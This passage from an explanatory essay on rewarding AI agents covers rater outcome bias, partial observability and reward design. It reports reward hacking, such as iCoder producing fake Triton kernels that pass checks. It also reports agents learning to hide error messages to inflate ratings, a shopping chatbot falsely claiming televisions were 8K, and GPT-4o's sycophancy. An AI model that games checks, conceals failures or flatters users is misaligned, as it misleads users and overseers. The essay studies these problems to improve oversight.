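Unlike the original students, most of the new participants thought the result *should* count. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and their ratings still differed by 0.75 points between success and death. Much of the overall effect may therefore come from people's beliefs about what makes a decision good, rather than from a failed attempt to ignore the result. Neither study included a version without a result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

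### How far a result should move a fair rater

Results can be fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a decision maker may know things that the rater doesn't, and a bad result then suggests that the decision maker had reason to expect trouble. They told their participants everything relevant to rule this out. They returned to the question in *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992). According to a reply by Lipshitz, also called *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias. Lipshitz answered that researchers can study the habit without settling whether it is a bias.

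Bayes' rule gives the right size for the adjustment. Suppose a rater can't see whether a coding agent used the careful repair method, which works 70% of the time, or the quick one, which works 60% of the time. After seeing the result, the rater should calculate

odds of careful = earlier odds × P(result | careful) / P(result | quick)

If the two methods seemed equally likely beforehand, a success raises the chance that the agent was careful from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 54%. The table also covers the earlier examples of crashing servers, where the verifier records every crash as a failure.

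| Servers | After a success | After an unexplained failure | After a crash shown in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crash | 54% | 43% | – |
| Crash in 20% of all attempts | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| Crash in 30% of careful and 10% of quick attempts | 48% | 53% | 75% |

When careful work causes more crashes than careless work, a fair rater should think slightly better of an agent that failed, and much better of one that crashed the server. If the agent's log shows which method it used, the result should not change the rater's judgment. A result deserves much more weight when good and bad conduct have very different chances of success. If a sound method solves a problem 90% of the time and guessing solves it 10% of the time, one success should raise the rater's estimate that the agent used the sound method from 50% to 90%.

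Both versions of the bypass case described the same decision with the same risks, so a fair rater would have rated them the same. When the physician made the decision, the ratings from Aiyer's participants differed by 1.36 points on a six-point range.

A rater who knows the result can also cause it to be counted twice. Suppose half of an agent's reward is the test result and half is a rater's score for conduct, and the rater takes 0.2 off that score after any failure. If a correct fix fails the test because the server crashed, the agent loses 0.6 instead of 0.5.

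### Famous names and expectations about AI

Names also influence model raters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a language model act as an investor and choose which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They added a line to the prompt saying the business model was backed by Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's coauthors. The two famous names raised the rating by about 13 percentage points compared with Kazemi's.

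Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but some of the increase could be reasonable. A startup with a famous backer may really be more likely to succeed, because it will find money and customers more easily. Such an increase would be harder to defend if the question were about the quality of a patch. The experiment also used only one pair of business models, with 20 runs for each name and no version without an endorsement. Rewording the question moved the ratings by as much as 28 points, so 13 points is not unusually large for this kind of rater.

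If the task description contains the famous name, the endorsement is a circumstance. It affects every attempt at the task, so a group comparison removes its effect if it raises all the scores equally. But if the agent writes that a well-known programmer has approved its patch, the endorsement is conduct, and training will reinforce it whenever it raises the score.

People's expectations about AI affect their ratings too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Their attitudes toward AI, measured at least a week earlier, predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. Skeptics caught more errors than people who favored automation, who accepted too many wrong figures. Participants also accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply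 a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An agent whose work goes to an enthusiastic or busy rater may get credit for errors that another rater would have caught.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

Raters often see a short log or a final message instead of everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what agents learn from such ratings. In their model, the rater considers everything that could have happened and averages its value:

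rating = Σ P(events | what the rater saw) × value(events)

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 1, a skipped one 0 and a failed one −1. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation, so the rating is −0.2. A visible error gets −1. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating by 0.8, although the computer is in the same state. If the rater always assumed that a missing entry meant a hidden failure, the agent would gain nothing by hiding the error.

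Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. If a successful installation normally produces no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped it, the agent learns to print long logs that users don't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that wrongly looks best must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

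These incentives apply even when the agent isn't responsible for the failure. For example, a download site being down is a circumstance, but hiding the resulting error is conduct. In a further mathematical example, the agent learns to "hide bad luck" and to accept a loss to reveal good luck. Raters who blame agents for bad luck therefore add noise to the reward and also give agents a reason to conceal what happened.

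Developers could instead use a model of the rater's beliefs to infer what the rater values. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all of them, while training that used the simulated rater's exact beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The method can fail because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings cannot show how the rater would value the two cases separately.

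It is also unrealistic to write down a person's beliefs about everything a computer might have done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies this by assuming that raters add up the values of an attempt's features, each weighted by how strongly they believe the feature is present. This assumption also covers raters who see the whole attempt but misunderstand it.

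Where possible, developers can show raters the whole attempt. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests reward models and other automated raters on pairs of complete attempts, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Both attempts in a pair share the same user request and environment, so only the agent's conduct differs. The attempts average about 11 turns and run up to 64. No rater was consistently best in every category, so full access doesn't guarantee good judgment.

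### Feedback before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got much better behavior from AI agents by asking for feedback after the result was known, although outcome bias is a reason to ask before. They trained shopping chatbots that could see the details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and judged the service. When it gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the value of the purchases fell until customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three televisions were 8K.

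The alternative, called hindsight simulation, first simulates the purchase and shows the judge whether the product meets the customer's needs. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who each gave a rating before and after learning whether the product was suitable. In the table, value is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one at the lowest price.

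| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Later rating | Value to the customer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so developers who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

This doesn't contradict Baron and Hershey. Everyone already knew the odds at roulette, so the outcome gave no information about the gambler's thinking, but the television's resolution showed whether the chatbot had told the truth about something it could see and the customer couldn't. If the product listing didn't give the resolution and the customer bought the television anyway, luck would matter again, because an honest chatbot would get a good or bad rating depending on what arrived.

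### User feedback and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* says the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained that the update had added a new reward based on immediate feedback from users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update.

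The launch decision also relied on user reactions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it after users rated it well in a trial. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The flattery was the model's own conduct. A user's mood at the start of a conversation is a circumstance, and if a cheerful user would give a thumbs-up to any answer, the effect averages out. But the model can also change the user's mood, and a resulting thumbs-up rewards whatever the model said to change it. A reward model trained on old ratings could fail to distinguish the mood a user arrived with from the mood the model caused. For example, if people with good news tend to press thumbs-up and also tend to receive congratulations,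 the reward model may learn to favor congratulations in general.

OpenAI's account doesn't measure how much any of this contributed. Its early assessment was that several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can miss serious faults, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Long-term satisfaction would be harder to win with flattery, but it also depends on more events that the model has nothing to do with.

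### Choosing what the rater knows

Telling people to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough, since the students Baron and Hershey tested showed the bias even when they thought results were irrelevant. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions reduced the bias. An agent's written reasoning could draw attention to its intentions in the same way, but if that reasoning affects the reward, the agent may learn to write what pleases the rater.

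Developers can hide the result from a model rater more easily than from a person, because they can delete it from the prompt and start with a fresh copy. But an agent's log often ends with its own test results, and cutting those out also hides whether the agent checked its work. Removing names also has limits because, as Camuffo and colleagues note, models tend to favor writing that resembles their own. Developers can measure the effect of a name by giving a model rater the same patch under several names. As with severity, a correction measured with one prompt may not work with another.

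Developers can also collect two ratings, one before the rater learns the result and one after. The later rating is better if the result revealed something the agent knew or should have checked, such as a television's resolution, and the earlier rating is better if it revealed only chance, such as a server crash the agent didn't cause. Someone still has to decide which kind of result it was, and the second rating adds to the cost.

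Modeling the rater's beliefs is the least developed of these remedies. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values, provided that the ratings contain enough information to determine those values. Otherwise, as one of their examples shows, the correction can select values that fit the ratings perfectly but lead to worse behavior than ordinary training does. They also mention the simpler option of combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with fewer expensive ones based on everything the agent did.

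## What a reward leaves out once circumstances are removed

A rater who scores an agent's work before seeing the result can't penalize the agent for a crashed server, but may also miss whether the work achieved its purpose. A reward for results captures whether it did, but also reflects luck. In the psychologists' terms, rewards for observed conduct tend to be deficient and rewards for results tend to be contaminated, and correcting one fault often makes the other worse.

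Suppose the ways an agent might work differ in craftsmanship, with a variance of 3, and in foresight, with a variance of 1, and that these qualities are unrelated. Good performance is their sum. A rater who reads the code sees only the craftsmanship, so the rating accounts for 75% of the variance in good performance. The result reflects both qualities plus luck, which here has a variance of 12. The average result of n attempts accounts for this share:

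4 / (4 + 12/n)

The figure is 25% for one attempt, 75% for nine and 97% for 100. Adding ratings never raises it above 75%, because ratings contain no information about foresight. For developers who can run many attempts, deficiency is therefore a bigger problem than luck, as long as the luck doesn't depend on what the agent does.

### The military's search for a better measure

In the 1980s the US military selected recruits with ten written aptitude tests and usually checked those tests against a convenient measure, grades in training, which also came mostly from written tests. A recruit who reads quickly does better on both, so the aptitude tests could look more useful than they were. The military's Job Performance Measurement Project tried to replace grades with a more relevant measure, performance on the job.

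The benchmark was the hands-on test, in which a soldier carries out job tasks while an examiner scores them. These tests were expensive and disrupted normal work, so the services also tried cheaper substitutes. The National Research Council collected the correlations between scores on the substitutes and scores on the hands-on tests.

| Substitute | Jobs studied | Correlation with hands-on score |
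|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do the tasks | 3 in the Air Force | .54 to .81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 15 in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps | .35 to .61 |
| Written test of training-course material | 9 in the Army | .14 to .58 |
| Job-specific performance ratings | 9 in the Army | .18 to .28 |

Random error lowers all of these figures. For engine-room machinists in the Navy, the correlation between the written and hands-on tests was .43. If the reliabilities are .72 for the hands-on test and .85 for the written one, correcting for random error raises the correlation to .43 / √(.72 × .85) = .55. That is still far from 1, so the two tests measure partly different things.

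The low correlation between ratings and hands-on tests doesn't show which measure is at fault, even though it makes ratings look like the worst substitute. Other Army research suggested that ratings reflect effort, leadership, discipline and fitness, which the services care about and hands-on tests don't cover. Gottfredson distinguishes between what people can do and what they typically do. An examiner sees what a soldier can do during a test, while a supervisor may also know how hard the soldier works on an ordinary day.

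The hands-on test also depended on a judgment of how much each task mattered. For Marine riflemen, shooting made up 25% of the total score, 12 basic duties 60%, and advanced tasks 15%. An aptitude score that the Marines used to assign recruits correlated .51 with land navigation but only .13 with shooting and .02 with throwing grenades. Shifting weight from shooting to navigation would therefore have made the aptitude score look like a better predictor of performance. The Marines relied on experts to set the weights, since further measurement could not have determined how much shooting matters to the job.

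### Objective and subjective measures

Ratings and output counts also diverge in civilian jobs. Bommer and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .389 between them in 1995, which means that the two kinds of measure share only about 15% of their variance. If ratings were just a noisy version of output counts, correcting for the noise should have brought the correlation close to 1.

Ratings and counts can still be equally useful for choosing a hiring test. Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) studied 212 maintenance, mechanical and field service workers and found that a set of five ability tests predicted supervisors' ratings and the quantity of output about equally well. The two measures aren't necessarily interchangeable, though. If a test correlates .30 with each of them, what the test measures contributes only .30 × .30 = .09 to the correlation between them. The rest of each measure could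 reflect completely different things. That matters more in AI training than in hiring, because training pushes the agent toward whatever raises the reward, including the parts that no test predicts.

### Answering for what one can't control

The controllability principle, the accounting rule that Holmström contrasted with his own, holds that people should answer only for what they can control. Machida (2021) connects it with the idea that responsibility should match authority, and cites research in which a lack of control increased managers' stress and reduced their performance. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* surveyed 440 managers and found that the principle affected performance entirely through how managers understood their roles, such as whether their duties were clear or conflicting. The principle had no significant effect on top managers, who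 seemed to cope better with events beyond their control.

Critics argue that the principle can also remove useful incentives. Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 managers and argues that less controllable measures can have benefits. The most direct evidence comes from a decision-making experiment in Zureich's *The (un)controllability principle* (2023). Participants whose pay depended on factors they couldn't control made better decisions, even though their pay was less closely tied to their own choices. Zureich suggests that people who focus on a goal ignore information that seems irrelevant to it, and that a factor seems more relevant once it affects their pay. The benefit was larger when the uncontrollable factors were more informative.

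People also disagree about what is controllable. In four experiments, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates could judge controllability differently even when the actual degree of control was the same (*Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*). Letting supervisors decide case by case caused problems at an international bank, according to a study summarized by Management And Accounting Web. In applying the bank's bonus plan, supervisors added factors that weren't in it, ignored some that were, and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard behind the plan.

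Shared work complicates the principle further. *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan, 2007) considers two people who develop ideas together and then work separately on related tasks. If each person's pay excluded everything the other had influenced, it would exclude most of their joint work.

Fairness and stress are reasons to protect people, but they have no obvious role in a policy update. The argument about learning applies better to agents, because an agent whose reward never depends on outages has nothing to gain from checking whether a service is up. But Zureich's explanation concerns human attention, and the experiment doesn't show that agents would respond the same way.

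### When a correction removes good conduct

An agent can't prevent a server from restarting, but it can save its work in case it does. Suppose restarts interrupt 10% of attempts and ruin any unsaved work, while saved work survives. The agent succeeds in 80% of uninterrupted attempts if it doesn't save its progress, and in 79% if it does, because saving takes time. If every attempt counts, the average reward is 0.79 with saving and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 without. If the training program drops interrupted attempts, the averages are 0.79 and 0.80, so the agent learns not to save.

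The table adds two more invented cases. The first is modeled on Anthropic's experiment with memory limits. A method that installs large software packages runs out of memory half the time and succeeds in 90% of the remaining runs, while a leaner method always fits in memory and succeeds 75% of the time. In the second case, a quick database command works 95% of the time. In the other 5%, it collides with another user's work and destroys data, and the reward is −10. A slower command is safe and succeeds 90% of the time.

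| Choice | Average reward, all attempts | Average reward, unlucky attempts dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Save progress / don't save | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| Lean method / large packages | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Safe command / quick command | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.90 / 1.00 |

In all three cases, dropping the unlucky attempts makes the worse choice look better. This assumes users face the same risks the agent faced in training.

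Developers can hold an agent responsible for taking a risk without holding it responsible for how the risk turned out. They can do this by using Pan and Schölkopf's division of a result into skill and luck. Suppose the agent uses the lean method and the large packages equally often, so that its average reward is 0.60. Choosing the packages lowers its expected reward to 0.45, and this loss of 0.15 counts against the agent whether or not the memory runs out. Whether the packages fit is luck, worth +0.45 if they do and −0.45 if they don't. If developers remove only the luck from the reward, the agent still has a reason to choose the lean method.

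The drawback is that the developer needs to know how often each choice goes wrong. Dropping crashed attempts is simpler because it needs no such estimate, but it treats a risk the agent chose the same as one nobody could have avoided. It suits faults that are equally likely whatever the agent does.

### Correct results from the wrong conduct

A reward for results can also be deficient when luck plays no part. iCoder, for example, was trained to write kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. According to Yang and colleagues, the initial reward required the correct numerical output and a kernel written in Triton, a language for such programs. The model found ways to meet both requirements without having the kernel do the requested work. Some of its programs passed the calculation to existing software behind a nominal Triton wrapper, and others launched a kernel that merely copied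 values to the output.

The developers' AI agent then added eligibility gates, which are checks that a program must pass before its result counts. They look for evidence that the kernel actually ran, for kernels that only copy data, and for calculations handed to other software. After that, the reward was as follows:

| What the program did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gave the correct result with a speedup of more than 1.05 times | 1.0 |
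| Gave the correct result without that speedup | 0.5 |
| Compiled but gave a wrong result | 0.2 |
| Failed to compile | 0.05 |
| Failed an eligibility gate | 0 |

Yang and colleagues explain that a penalty alone would have left some reward for cheating. For example, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for a fast but fake program would leave 0.7, more than an honest program gets for a correct but slow result.

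The gates were too strict at first. Some tasks require the whole calculation to happen in the new kernel, but KernelBench, another set of tasks, lets a program keep part of the original software. A uniform ban on using other software therefore rejected legitimate programs that were faster. The final version applies the ban only to tasks that forbid using other software.

This repair made the reward depend partly on conduct again, but someone had to decide which conduct was legitimate. It also differs from iCoder's rule for server faults, which leaves an attempt out because its quality is unknown. A program that fails a gate gets a score of 0 because the developers know it didn't do the job.

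### Rewarding steps as well as results

A reward for results gives no credit to an agent that does nine things right and the tenth wrong. Developers can add rewards for intermediate progress, such as the share of tests passed, but these can favor the wrong approach. In the earlier example, where nine of the ten tests are trivial, an agent may earn most of the reward with a design it would have to discard to pass the last test.

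Pu and colleagues argue against partial credit for this reason. They trained their AppWorld agent twice, once with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and once with the share of tests passed as the reward. The agent solved 79.5% of test tasks with the all-or-nothing reward and 77.7% with partial credit. They call the difference suggestive because they trained only one agent each way. It is safer to conclude that partial credit wasn't necessary in their setup, which used 32 attempts per task. Within about ten training steps, there were no more groups in which every attempt failed, so all-or-nothing rewards soon gave the agent something to learn from.

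Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, present the best evidence for the other side. They added a reward for the share of an agent's tool calls that were valid, meaning that the tool could execute them. They calculated the advantages for task success and valid calls separately, then combined them:

advantage = (1 − λ) × A_success + λ × A_valid

λ sets the weight on valid calls. The combined reward gave better results with all six pairs of models and tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

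| Task and model | Untrained | Reward for results | Results and valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python, 4 billion parameters | 47.9 | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics with Python, 8 billion | 51.3 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Questions about images, 4 billion | 42.4 | 44.3 | 49.3 |
| Questions about images, 8 billion | 48.8 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| Simulated household tasks, 4 billion | 17.9 | 17.8 | 24.3 |
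| Simulated household tasks, 8 billion | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Failed calls may do lasting harm because they stay in the text the agent reads before each later action. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted failed calls into the histories of unfinished household tasks without changing the simulated world or the number of steps left. This reduced the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. An error message from a broken server might have a similar effect, so one piece of bad luck could worsen the agent's later conduct.

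The two findings conflict less than they appear to. On the household tasks, training on results alone achieved nothing, so it was an easy baseline to beat. When every attempt in a group fails, a reward for results can't rank the attempts, but a reward for the share of valid calls still can. Pu and colleagues address the same lack of information by making more attempts per group. An experiment that adds the reward for valid calls to groups of 32 is still missing.

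The reward for valid calls can still depend on circumstances, because a sensible call may count as invalid if a tool is down. An agent can also raise its share of valid calls by making pointless ones. If one of its two calls is valid, it scores 0.5, and eight more trivial valid calls would raise that to 0.9.

A third experiment, from an earlier stage of iCoder's training, suggests how to combine the two kinds of signal. Yang and colleagues gave a copy of the model extra information about each task, consisting of a plan and the model's earlier failed answers with the verifier's feedback. They then measured which parts of a new answer this better-informed copy considered more likely. One version of the training reinforced whatever the copy preferred. Another used only the verifier's judgment of the whole answer. The last version let the verifier decide whether to reinforce an answer, and used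 the copy's preferences to decide how much each part should count:

advantage of a part = A × ((1 − λ) + λw)

A is the advantage based on the verifier's result, and w is a positive, bounded weight that reflects the copy's preferences. When λ is between 0 and 1, the weight can't turn a penalty into a reward. The table gives three of the 11 scores.

| Training signal | VerilogEval (chip design) | RealBench (chip design) | KernelBench, easiest level |
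|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 73.9 | 9.0 | 40 |
| Copy's preferences only | 57.4 | 4.7 | 29 |
| Verifier's result only | 79.3 | 6.0 | 44 |
| Result, weighted by preferences | 84.7 | 26.7 | 40 |

Following the copy's preferences alone made the model worse than before on every score with a known starting value. Combining those preferences with the result did better than using the result alone on 10 of the 11 scores. The preferences could identify promising parts of an answer but were a poor guide to whether the answer worked.

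### A judge that liked the wrong advice

Language models can rate conduct without waiting for a result, but they may reward good writing instead of good decisions. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) tested several systems that advise a university on how to help its students. At four points in a course, the systems used records of 800 Open University students to choose between a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload and no action. A benchmark called Outcome-Q compared these choices with a rule Atkinson had written, and a language model separately rated the systems' answers.

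Two of the systems used GPT-4o, one with a document search and the other with a database search. The document-search version matched the rule 65% of the time on average and the database version 56%, the lowest in the study. Yet the judge scored the database version higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.74, which Atkinson attributes to better-presented answers. Two other systems always chose the same action but used different models to explain it, and they scored 0.85 and 0.92. The judge's top score, though, went to one of the most accurate systems.

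The benchmark's rule uses each student's final result, which nobody could have known on day 14, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible at the time. Atkinson also helped develop the kind of system that performed best. Some of the reported figures conflict too. One system reportedly matched the rule for 89.8% of students on day 56 but recommended action for 43.6 percentage points too many of them, which would make at least 43.6% of its decisions wrong. The comparison of the two search systems doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that a judge can prefer the less accurate adviser.

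### Measures that lose their validity with use

A measure that works well in a pilot study may become less reliable or valid as an organization keeps using it. Gottfredson calls this risk susceptibility to compromise. Raters may become careless or more lenient. Examiners may stop enforcing time limits or start giving hints. Test takers may tell others what is in the test, which is hard to prevent when hands-on testing takes weeks and only a few people can take the test at once. Supervisors and employees may also start gaming the ratings once pay depends on them.

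Verifiers avoid some of these problems because fatigue and pity don't affect them. But training puts them under far more pressure than a workplace test faces, because it reinforces any trick that earns reward. The kernel reward looked reasonable until iCoder began training on it. Egashira and colleagues' tolerant verifier likewise accepted a growing share of wrong answers as training went on. So a measure's accuracy before training is weak evidence of its accuracy afterward.

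Gottfredson suggests revising tests often and using alternative versions. AI developers can do the same with hidden tests and keep one measure out of training. If the training reward keeps rising while the separate measure stays flat or falls, the agent may be exploiting the reward. The separate measure also needs protection, because developers who repeatedly use it to choose between models will gradually select models that benefit from its faults.
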